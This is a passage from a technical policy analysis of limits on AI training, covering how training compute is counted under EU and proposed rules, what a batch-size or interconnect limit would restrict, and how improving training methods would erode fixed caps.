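An older proposal would have limited how fast training compute could grow instead of capping it at a fixed level. The largest permitted run would have increased by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 1.58, and so would have taken five years to grow tenfold. Doubling every six months, the pace that Sastry and colleagues reported, is 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. Starting from Llama 3 405B, the growth limit would have allowed about 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, compared with 6 × 10^26 on the trend. Regulators would not have had to decide which level of compute is dangerous, but the proposal therefore included no level at which growth would stop.

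Another older design set thresholds at two levels and applied them to the whole causal history of a computation, counting every earlier computation whose results contributed to the model. The total for a model adapted from another would have included the original's total, so a developer could not have hidden compute in an earlier stage. But the web now contains a great deal of text written by chatbots. Taken literally, the rule would count the training of those chatbots toward any model that learns from their text, which would eventually put nearly every new model over any fixed threshold.

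### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Any workable rule therefore has to leave some compute uncounted. Published estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes. This mattered little when the later stages used little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 1% as much compute to fine-tune Llama 3 405B (train it further on selected examples) as to pretrain it. For DeepSeek-R1, they report that about 20% of the compute went into training after pretraining.

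Executive Order 14110 did not specify whether fine-tuning counted toward its compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a developer could have stopped just short of the threshold, then continued training and called it fine-tuning. But they did not want all fine-tuning to count. The model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, and fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, so a regulator would have had to track many trivial cases.

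One proposal is to count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The figure comes from a scaling law in which a model's error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The error measurements used vary by about 1%, so the threshold is based on a 2% improvement, which is large enough to be confident that it is real. This requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) times the compute, an increase of 14.4%, which is rounded up to 15%. The rule would create a new gap, because a developer with a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could add 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning without counting it and end up above 10^26.

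The European Commission closes this gap for a single company by treating everything a developer does to its model after the large pretraining run starts as part of the same model, and adding the compute to the same total. A different company that modifies the model normally takes on the legal duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. It could take an open model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and add 2.9 × 10^24, for a total of nearly 1.2 × 10^25, without becoming responsible for the model. This simplification is tolerable for a threshold, but a cap with the same rule would let companies pass a model along a chain, each adding a little less than a third.

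For reinforcement learning, a rule must also specify whether to count only the compute used to update the parameters or also the compute used to generate the attempts that the model learns from. Erben and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so leaving out the games would reduce the total more than 500-fold. Erben and colleagues would count the games, because the moves depended on the program's state at the time and would have been much less useful for training a different program. The difference is smaller for language models, since generating the attempts takes about a fifth of the FLOP in the breakdown given earlier.

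### Synthetic data and teacher models

Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate this text, including the computation for text that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text.

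The Commission also does not count the compute used to train the teacher, which is the model that wrote the new model's training data or whose answers the new model (the student) imitates. The uncounted compute could be large. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can match a teacher's abilities with up to ten times less compute, though this is a rough upper figure because it comes from experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. They suggest that if the teacher is above the threshold, the student should face the same duties, even if it is well below the threshold itself.

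They also worry that a developer could train a very large teacher, never release it, and sell only the small student. A cap would deal with this case better than a threshold does, because training the teacher would be illegal. Teachers that already exist are harder to deal with. MIRI's proposal lets people continue to use existing models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Unless the counting rules prevented it, a developer could use its full compute allowance to train a new model that learns from them.

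### Several sites and merged models

If the rule counts compute per model, the location of the chips should not matter. The Commission's formula for estimating compute from hardware does not include location. A rule that counted compute per data centre would be easy to avoid, because a developer could split a run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP among four linked sites and report 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP for each.

A developer can also train separate versions of a model at different sites and average their parameters at the end, which requires much less communication between the sites. The Commission adds together the compute of all the merged versions. Erben and colleagues see a drawback in this rule, because merging two models adds up their compute without improving the result in proportion. A strict count would discourage the developers who routinely merge parallel versions. A cap would probably still need one,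 because otherwise a developer could split any large run into versions that each stay within the limit.

### Errors in the estimate

The total is uncertain even when everyone agrees on what to count. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a model that its developer reports at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have taken up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues compared estimates from hardware with estimates from model size for 23 cases and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the two estimates were 8 × 10^24 and 1.12 × 10^25, the mean would be about 9.5 × 10^24, just below the threshold.

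Under a cap, an error of this size could make a run illegal, so a cautious developer would aim for perhaps three-quarters of the permitted amount. The Commission also counts every operation equally, regardless of how many bits the numbers have, unlike BIS's measure for chips. Training with shorter numbers would therefore save a developer time without reducing the run's operation count.

### One model, several totals

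In a hypothetical case, the limit is 10^25 FLOP and a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters. The developer pretrains it on 12 trillion tokens and fine-tunes it on 0.2 trillion. In reinforcement learning, the model writes and learns from 1.5 trillion tokens. Part of the pretraining text comes from the developer's older model, which has 400 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developer kept 1 trillion of the 3 trillion tokens that the older model wrote, and published none of them.

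| Computation | FLOP (× 10^24) | Running total (× 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 0.9 | 8.2 |
| Reinforcement learning: writing attempts and comparing them with a reference model | 0.6 | 8.8 |
| Synthetic data that the developer kept | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| Synthetic data that the developer discarded | 1.6 | 11.2 |
| Training of the older model | 36 | 47.2 |

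If only pretraining counts, the model is under the limit at 7.2 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that updates the model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. This includes reinforcement learning but not text that an older model wrote in advance, so the total is 8.8 × 10^24, still under the limit. The Commission's guidelines, written for the same law in the same year, also count the computation used to generate that text, which brings the total to 11.2 × 10^24 and puts the model over the limit.

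Without altering the model, the developer could also bring the Commission's count back down to 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing the 3 trillion tokens. The proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos would attach duties to the model either way, because training its teacher took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

None of these definitions is obviously wrong, but a developer who knows which one applies can move computation into whatever category it leaves out. Erben and colleagues expect each new definition to create an incentive to do this. They therefore recommend counting all computation by default and listing the exceptions, so that a new technique counts until the regulator exempts it.

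### Is compute too poor a proxy for danger?

Even a perfect count would measure only computation, not what a model can do. A model's errors in predicting text fall fairly smoothly as compute increases, but abilities can appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, whose early versions scored close to zero at arithmetic before performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps result from scoring answers as simply right or wrong. The article argues that success in practice is often judged that way too, since what matters about a self-driving car, for instance, is how often it crashes. If abilities do appear abruptly, a cap set slightly below the largest safe model so far offers less assurance than it seems.

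Small additions of compute can also make a large difference. Erben and colleagues cite a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68% after about 2% more training, an increase too small to matter under any plausible cap. They add that such gains tend to be narrow and that small models seem to lack the flexible reasoning of large ones, which partly supports using compute as a proxy. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, criticises thresholds for encouraging developers to fit their models beneath them "without necessarily making those models less dangerous".

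The main reply is still that a regulator can calculate compute before training begins. This seems a good answer to anyone who prefers a cap based on test results, because a cap is meant to stop developers from finishing certain models. It doesn't establish that any particular number of FLOP separates safe models from dangerous ones, and MIRI doesn't claim that it does.

The EU can make corrections when training compute is a poor proxy for risk. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk, and it can accept a developer's argument that a model above that threshold is not one. Executive Order 14110 made another sort of correction by setting a lower threshold for biological models, since even a small one might do serious harm. Under a cap, a harmless model above the limit would need an exemption before training. MIRI suggests exemptions for areas such as medical technology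 and self-driving vehicles.

A cap on training compute could restrict many applications. The Commission's guidelines give examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP that would not count as general-purpose, including ones that transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather. To exempt such models from a cap at or below that size, an official would have to predict from a training plan whether the finished model would stay that narrow. Counting FLOP was supposed to make such predictions about abilities unnecessary.

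## What would a limit on batch size restrict?

A limit on batch size would mainly restrict how fast a developer can train a model, whereas a compute cap restricts the total computation used to train it. Training steps run one after another, so a developer using small batches can keep only a limited number of chips busy. How much a limit would slow a run depends on how large a batch the developer could otherwise have used effectively, which engineers have measured because they want to train faster.

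### Why larger batches stop helping

At each step, the software uses the tokens in the batch to estimate the average gradient over all the text the model could learn from. With a small batch, the estimate is mostly noise. It becomes more accurate as the batch grows, until doubling the batch hardly changes it.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, the OpenAI study that defined the critical batch size, locates the change between these two cases with a quantity called the gradient noise scale. Its simplest form is:

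B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

G is the true gradient and |G|² is its squared length. The term tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradients that individual examples would give. When the batch size equals the noise scale, the error in the estimated gradient is about as large as the gradient itself. Under some simplifying assumptions, the best improvement a developer can expect from one step is:

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + B_noise / B)

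A batch one tenth the size of the noise scale achieves 9% of the maximum, a batch equal to the noise scale achieves 50%, and a batch ten times the noise scale achieves 91%. A still larger batch could add at most another 9 percentage points.

The same reasoning gives a trade-off for a whole training run. To reach a given level of performance, a developer needs some minimum number of steps, S_min, even with enormous batches, and some minimum amount of data, E_min, even with tiny ones. The critical batch size, B_crit, is E_min divided by S_min. Rearranged, the study's formula becomes:

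steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

data = E_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

| Batch size, as a multiple of the critical size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Data and compute, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 17 | 1.06 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 16 | 1.06 | 17 |

The OpenAI researchers tested the formula by training models at many batch sizes. For each size, they separately chose the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. The formula fitted most of their tasks well. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for a small image model to at least 10 million observations for a system that played the video game Dota 2. It also typically grew tenfold or more during a training run. As a model improves, the gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same, so estimating the gradient's direction takes more data.

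### Measurements on language models

In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) measured the critical batch size for language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They first trained each model with batches of about 131,000 tokens, on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and recorded its error on text it had not seen. Then they trained it again at batch sizes from about 33,000 to 8.4 million tokens and counted the steps it took to reach the same error. Ideally, doubling the batch size would always halve the number of steps, so a larger batch would waste no computation. They defined the critical batch size as the largest at which a run needs at most 20% more steps than this ideal.

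That definition is stricter than OpenAI's, under which a run at the critical batch size uses twice the minimum data. By OpenAI's formula, a run already uses 20% more data than the minimum at a fifth of the critical batch size. A law that referred only to "the critical batch size" could therefore mean either of two numbers, one five times the other.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the critical batch size grows because models get larger or because developers train them on more data. When they increased both together, their fitted curve gave a critical batch size about 3.5 times as large for a model 14 times as large. When they kept the data fixed, the same increase in model size raised the critical batch size by only about 26%. A limit on batch size would therefore mainly slow training runs that use a lot of data, whatever the size of the model.

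*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the result from Zhang and colleagues to choose batch sizes, in the form B_crit = 22.91 × D^0.47, where D is the number of training tokens. For 3 billion tokens, this gives about 660,000 tokens per batch, so a limit of 1 million would not affect such a small research run. For the 15.6 trillion tokens of Llama 3 405B, it gives about 36 million, more than twice the largest batch Meta used. The second figure is a long extrapolation, since Zhang and colleagues' main experiments used at most about 25 billion tokens.

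In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found a way to measure the critical batch size at different points in a run. They took saved copies of the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. From each copy, they resumed training with several batch sizes for another 2 billion tokens. They looked for the largest batch that left the model's error within 0.01 of what smaller batches achieved, a tolerance they admit is arbitrary.

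In both models, the critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. That is about 17 million tokens, close to the 16 million that Meta settled on. The gradient noise scale was several orders of magnitude too low as an estimate of this size. Merrill and colleagues had expected problems with it, because OpenAI's derivation assumes a simpler method of updating the parameters than the one developers use for language models. A regulator therefore could not calculate a sensible limit from the noise scale and would need test runs like these.

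The two groups agree reasonably well where their results can be compared. For a run of about 600 billion tokens, the formula gives a batch of 8 million tokens, and Merrill and colleagues' measurements suggest raising the batch from 4 million to 17 million tokens during the run. They agree less about larger runs. A limit of 20 million tokens would never slow anyone much if the critical size levels off, but it would slow the largest runs more every year if the critical size keeps growing roughly with the square root of the data. Merrill and colleagues tried to derive the square-root rule from their own curves but could not say whether it follows.

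### A smaller batch costs time, not quality

A developer limited to smaller batches can still train an equally good model. Smaller batches give a noisier gradient, so the software makes smaller adjustments, and the errors of successive steps largely cancel out. Below the critical batch size, sixteen steps on 1 million tokens each make about as much progress as one step on 16 million.

The experiments support this over a wide range of batch sizes. Zhang and colleagues found that between about 33,000 and 520,000 tokens per batch, halving the batch size roughly doubled the steps needed to reach the same error. The smallest batches were harder to tune, but the difference was minor.

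Merrill and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They trained the 1-billion-parameter model three times on the same amount of data, once with batches of 4 million tokens, once with batches of 17 million, and once with batches that grew from 4 million to 17 million. The growing schedule took 43% fewer steps than the small batches, and the large batches took 75% fewer. The final training errors were almost the same, at 2.549 for the small batches, 2.551 for the large ones and 2.543 for the growing schedule. The small batches did best on a separate measure based on question-answering tests.

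Small batches even reduce the computation needed for training. By OpenAI's formula, a developer who moves from the critical batch size to a sixteenth of it needs 8.5 times as many steps but 47% less data. By the stricter definition of Zhang and colleagues, the reduction in data is at most about a sixth, because training at their critical batch size wastes less data. If a government imposed both a batch limit and a compute cap, the batch limit would therefore slightly weaken the cap, since developers could reach a given performance with less compute.

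### How much training fits before a deadline

The equation C = 6NBS turns a batch limit into a limit on what a developer can finish by a certain date. If t is the shortest time in which the developer can complete a step and T is the time available, the run can have at most T/t steps. It follows that:

C ≤ 6 × N × B × T / t

A model with 10^12 active parameters that trains for 100 days at 2 seconds per step can complete 4.32 million steps. These inputs are round numbers chosen for illustration and do not describe any particular model.

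| Limit on batch size | Tokens processed in 100 days | Largest run | H100s in use, at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million tokens | 69 trillion | 4 × 10^26 FLOP | 120,000 |
| 4 million tokens | 17 trillion | 1 × 10^26 FLOP | 30,000 |
| 1 million tokens | 4.3 trillion | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 7,500 |

With a limit of 1 million tokens, a developer that owns 120,000 H100s could use only 7,500 of them for this run unless it found a way to shorten the steps. Unlike a chip limit, a batch limit would let the developer use the rest for other work and only prevent it from concentrating its chips on one model.

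The limit would barely affect a developer with few chips. With 7,500 H100s and a batch of 16 million tokens, each step in the example would take 32 seconds instead of 2, so the run would go no faster than with the smaller batch. In this respect the limit favours poorer developers over richer ones. A compute cap also stops the richest developers first, but any developer that trained for long enough would eventually reach it.

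### How short a step can be

The largest run in the table depends on the step time as much as on the batch size. A two-second step is shorter than the six seconds or so that Meta needed for a full-size step, but Meta's step covered 16 million tokens. With only 1 million, Meta's 16,384 chips could have done the arithmetic in about 0.4 seconds. Averaging the gradient would have taken at least another quarter of a second if the chips could not do both at once. At that pace, Llama 3 405B would have taken about 112 days instead of 67, even with sixteen times as many steps.

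This estimate is a best case, partly because of how developers divide a model among chips. One common method gives each group of chips a few of the model's layers and passes the data from group to group. Later groups have to wait for the first data to arrive, so the software cuts the batch into slices and feeds them in one after another. With 16 groups and 64 slices, the chips are busy 81% of the time under a simple schedule. With 16 slices they are busy 52% of the time, and with one slice, 6%. Better schedules can eliminate the waiting, but they need at least about twice as many slices as groups. A small batch can't be cut into many slices of a useful size.

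Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, a study for Epoch AI, calculated where such bottlenecks would end the growth of training runs. They built a mathematical model of a cluster and searched for the best way to divide a three-month run among its chips. For H100s with ordinary network links, efficiency began to drop noticeably at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. At about 2 × 10^31 FLOP they found a "latency wall", where the delays in starting each calculation and sending each message would make a three-month run impossible, however many chips were used.

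The formulas also give estimates for the shortest possible step and the shortest efficient one. A model with 100 blocks of layers must do at least 400 large multiplications in sequence. The formulas assume a delay of 9 microseconds for each, so no step can take less than 3.6 milliseconds. Even at steps well above this minimum, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. The simplified formula for an efficient run implies steps of about 0.12 seconds on idealised chips, or 0.3 seconds if the chips achieve 40% of their peak.

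| Step time | Where the figure comes from | Largest run with batches of 1 million tokens | H100s in use, at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Meta's full-size steps | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 2,500 |
| 2 seconds | The example above | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 7,500 |
| 0.3 seconds | Shortest efficient step | 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 50,000 |
| 3.6 milliseconds | Latency alone | 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP | More than 4 million |

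All four rows assume 10^12 active parameters and 100 days. Nobody could keep the chips in the last row at 40% utilization, so the true number of chips would be far higher. The third row matters most for policy because it suggests that a limit of 1 million tokens, a sixteenth of what Meta used in 2024, might still permit a run several times larger than Llama 3 405B within 100 days. To keep the example below 10^25 FLOP at that step time, the limit would have to be about 58,000 tokens. That is less than a tenth of the critical batch size for a small research run of 3 billion tokens, so the limit would also restrict many ordinary experiments.

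Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that these figures are simplified and could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude. The benefit of adding chips also declines gradually rather than stopping at a sharp limit. Where the network's capacity is the bottleneck, they expect ten times as many chips to provide perhaps five times as much useful computation, and a developer in a hurry might pay for that.

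### Longer runs and larger models

A batch limit doesn't cap total compute, because developers can train for longer. In the example with 2-second steps, a developer limited to 1 million tokens per batch could reach 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 1,600 days, or about four and a half years. Competition makes such long runs unattractive today, but a run of a year or more would make more sense if every competitor faced the same limit.

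A developer could also make the model larger, since the rule would not limit the number of parameters. Training a model with twice as many parameters on the same tokens takes twice the compute, but it takes no longer if the developer can spread the model over twice as many chips without slowing each step. This is easier with large models because their layers are wider, so the developer can divide each layer among more chips working in parallel.

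However, enlarging the model helps less than one would expect from the added FLOP. With 4.3 trillion tokens, a model of 10^12 parameters gets only about 4 tokens per parameter, while the usual rule of thumb is 20. If the developer keeps to 20, the model can have only 216 billion parameters, and the run uses 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP. With batches of 16 million tokens, the limits rise to 3.5 trillion parameters and 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. A sixteenfold cut in batch size thus reduces the largest run at this ratio 256-fold, because it reduces both the amount of data and the matching model size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find the same square relationship in their formulas.

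This makes a batch limit stronger than it first appears, at least against developers who want to use their compute efficiently. Those who ignored the rule of thumb would get models that are expensive to train and run for their capabilities. But according to Meta's findings, a developer with a large budget could shift moderately towards larger models and lose little performance.

Developers could also compensate for a limit on batch size by changing the shape of the model. Layers have to run in sequence, so a model with half as many layers can complete a step in about half the time, which would make up for halving the batch. Developers would have to make the remaining layers wider to keep the same number of parameters. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would reduce performance.

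### Copies that rarely synchronise

Some training methods do not combine what the copies of a model have learned at every step. In local stochastic gradient descent (local SGD), each copy updates its own parameters on its own data for many steps before the chips average the copies' parameters. SGD is the basic form of the procedure that adjusts parameters along an estimated gradient.

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", is Google DeepMind's version for language models. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) describes how several copies train separately for a fixed number of inner steps. An outer step then combines their changes into one shared model, from which every copy continues. The outer step usually uses momentum, which carries over part of the previous outer step's direction. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) report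 in *DiLoCo* that eight groups of chips trained this way did as well as fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less. They designed the method for groups of chips with poor connections between them, but it would also complicate any definition of batch size.

Suppose the limit is 1 million tokens and a developer trains eight copies of a model, each with batches of 1 million, and combines them every 500 steps. If the law defines a batch as the tokens used for one update of one copy, the batch is 1 million tokens and the developer complies. If it defines a batch as the tokens all eight copies process in a single step, the batch is 8 million. If it includes all the tokens processed between one combination and the next, the batch is 4 billion.

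The first definition would let the developer multiply its speed by the number of copies. In the 100-day example with 2-second steps, eight copies could process eight times as many tokens and use 60,000 H100s instead of 7,500. The extra computation might be less useful than in one synchronised run, although the result of Douillard and colleagues suggests that the loss is small with eight copies. The third definition would practically ban the method, because each copy could process only 250 tokens per step.

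Adding up the copies seems the most reasonable choice, but it requires a rule about which copies belong together. If a developer trains versions separately and averages them only at the end, nothing distinguishes them from unrelated models during the run. The authority would learn that they were parts of one model only when the developer merged them, after training had ended.

Copies may also run at different speeds, so that "the same step" has no clear meaning. A regulator could then count tokens per hour across all the copies instead of tokens per step. Multiplying that count by the size of the model gives the rate at which the developer uses FLOP to train it. Such a rule would limit speed more directly than a batch limit and would not depend on how the software arranges the steps, but the regulator would have to settle the same questions about what to count that it would face under a compute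 cap.

A limit on batch size would need careful wording even for conventional training. If a batch is too large for the chips' memory, the software can process it in parts and add up the gradients before it updates the parameters, as Zhang and colleagues did in their experiments. A rule that counted only the tokens on the chips at one moment would miss most of the batch. Because developers increase the batch size during a run, the law would also have to specify whether it limits the maximum or the average. A limit on the maximum would have no effect early in training, when even a small batch is above the critical size.

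### Batches in reinforcement learning

The unit of batch size is less obvious in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers counted observations in their experiments with games. For a language model, an official could count tasks, attempts or tokens. If a model makes 16 attempts at each of 512 tasks and writes 8,000 tokens per attempt, the batch size is 512 tasks, 8,192 attempts or about 66 million tokens.

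The developer could also collect all 66 million tokens of attempts and then split them into 66 updates of 1 million tokens each. By the last update, the model would be learning from attempts by a slightly older version of itself, which may make the training less effective. But a limit on tokens per update would not restrict how many chips the developer uses to generate attempts, and generating them takes up much of the time. To slow this step, the rule would also have to limit the size of each round of attempts.

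A single batch size limit for both pretraining and reinforcement learning would probably affect them unequally. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* predicts larger noise scales for tasks where success is rare or takes a long time to become clear, because the same action sometimes leads to a reward and sometimes does not. Its experiments fit this prediction. The noise scale was much higher for the full five-a-side version of Dota 2 than for a restricted one-against-one version, and lower for the simple game Pong than for the other Atari games. Success in long programming or research tasks can also be rare or slow to become clear, so a limit that hardly slowed pretraining could still slow reinforcement learning on them. Nobody appears to have measured this for current language models.

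### Interconnect limits as an alternative

No bill, treaty draft or paper seems to have proposed regulating batch size. The main provision of the draft treaty in *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Andrea Miotti co-wrote, is a ban on developing AI systems above a certain amount of compute. *Article VIII* of a draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict research into "distributed or decentralized training methods". This would cover work on DiLoCo but would not limit batch size.

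Limits on interconnect speed serve a similar purpose to limits on batch size. The formula for the largest training run that can finish before a deadline depends on batch size B and step time t only through the ratio B/t, so making every step take sixteen times as long has the same effect as cutting the batch size to a sixteenth. An interconnect limit raises t by slowing the exchange of data between chips. The speed of a network link is a property of equipment that an official can examine, whereas a developer can change the batch size in a configuration file.

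Slower links may also restrict training more than a smaller batch size would. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, halving the batch size reduces the largest efficient three-month run by a factor of four, while halving the network speed reduces it by a factor of sixteen if the network is the bottleneck. However, the formula assumes that the chips synchronise at every step, which DiLoCo was designed to avoid. A developer who can manage with 500 times less communication would be much less restricted by slow links.

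## Would these limits still bind as training methods improve?

DiLoCo weakens limits on the links between chips. Most other improvements in training methods weaken every kind of limit, because they let a developer reach the same level of ability with fewer FLOP. This algorithmic progress comes from better network designs, better data and better procedures for updating the parameters. The faster this progress is, the sooner a fixed limit stops being effective.

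### How fast methods improve

Many discussions start from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which estimates that the compute needed to reach a given error on standard tests of text prediction fell about threefold a year. MIRI assumed the same rate when it chose its cap. The paper fits a scaling law, with an added term for the date, to results from models published between 2012 and 2023. The data end before reasoning models appeared, and a test of text prediction would miss much of what reinforcement learning adds.

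Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate uses benchmark scores instead. It places models on a common scale of ability and compares how much compute models from different dates needed to reach the same level. Its central estimate is that the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year, with a range from 1 (no improvement in methods) to 50. Such estimates are hard to narrow because developers improved their methods and increased their budgets at the same time, and few publish their training compute.

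Also in December 2025, MIRI estimated that once a model has reached a given ability, the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Catching up is easier than leading because a follower can copy methods that already work and train on the leading model's answers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely.

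All these rates describe a period when people did most of the research. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

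The finding has weaknesses. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Any fixed limit would weaken faster if training methods improved faster. If the pace of improvement doubled, a threefold annual gain would become ninefold, and a cap would lose as much force in 18 months as it would otherwise have lost in three years. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods, would triple its pace by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%.

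### A cap of 10^24 FLOP after three years

Suppose a cap of 10^24 FLOP stays fixed while training methods improve. The table shows how much compute a developer would need, using the methods from when the cap began, to match a model trained at the cap with the improved methods. It also shows how far the authority would have to lower the cap to cancel out the improvement.

| Years after the cap begins | Equivalent at 3× a year | Equivalent at 6× a year | Lowered cap at 3× | Lowered cap at 6× |
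|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

If the largest runs of 2026 used about 10^27 FLOP, the upper end of the projection given earlier, a cap that began that year would allow equally capable models after a little over six years at the threefold rate, or just under four at the sixfold rate.

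MIRI's faster rates can't simply be extended in the same way. At 16-fold a year, the cap would be equivalent to 4 × 10^27 FLOP after three years. That is probably more than anyone has yet used for one run, so developers would have no existing model at that level to catch up with. Below the level of existing models, the catch-up rates may be appropriate, because developers could still study those models and, unless the rules prevented it, train on their answers.

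Lowering the cap each year would solve the problem in principle, but the authority would have to guess the rate. After three years, the two guesses in the table give caps that differ by a factor of eight. A cap of 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP is also below the level at which MIRI would start to require approval. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilization would reach it in about eight days, so a rule aimed at the largest companies would by then apply to university laboratories and small firms.

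Limits on chips and batch size also weaken as training methods improve. The US rule on remote access sets its threshold at 758 H100s, and better methods let that many chips train a more capable model every year. But a shortage of chips, unlike a cap on compute per training run, also leaves developers with less compute for finding better methods.

### Gains outside pretraining

A cap that counts only pretraining would miss a large part of recent progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses OpenAI's own measurements to show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A developer under such a cap could pretrain one model up to the limit, then keep improving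 it with reinforcement learning.

Counting reinforcement learning towards the compute cap would close the gap left by excluding it, but would not stop the method from becoming more efficient. Distillation causes a similar problem because the compute counted for a student model usually leaves out the compute used to train its teacher.

Developers can also train a model with less compute if they use more when they run it, letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem and choose the best. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example in which an ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10^24 when it can use repeated attempts and longer reasoning. The total extra compute needed to run the model this way depends on how often people use it.

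A model with 91 billion parameters, about the best size for 10^24 FLOP of training compute under the rule of thumb given earlier, needs roughly 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP to generate one token. A hundred attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, take 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP, or less than eight minutes on one H100 at 40% utilization. In practice it would take longer, since chips are less efficient at generating text. A company could easily afford this for a few thousand hard problems in AI research, but not for every question from millions of customers, so a cap on training restricts its own researchers less than its customers.

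### Many small experiments

A cap on single runs also doesn't limit how many experiments a company can run. A company with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilization can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for about 1,260 runs at the cap of 10^24 FLOP or 126,000 runs of 10^22 FLOP. The company could learn a great deal from these runs about how to train better models.

How much developers could learn from experiments below the cap is uncertain, because some methods help small models but not large ones, and others show their value only at large scale. A cap would therefore probably slow the search for better methods somewhat. MIRI's proposed ban on new methods in monitored runs would slow it further but would still allow the smaller experiments.

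### Would lifting a cap cause a jump?

Critics of caps and pauses often warn of an overhang, in which chips and training methods accumulate while a limit is in force and developers use them all at once when it ends. Progress would then jump, leaving less time to notice problems in models of intermediate ability.

Something like this has happened without regulation. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* attributes much of the speed of the current AI boom to untapped potential, since chip manufacturing was already an enormous industry before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Developers could grow quickly by buying a larger share of existing factories' capacity.

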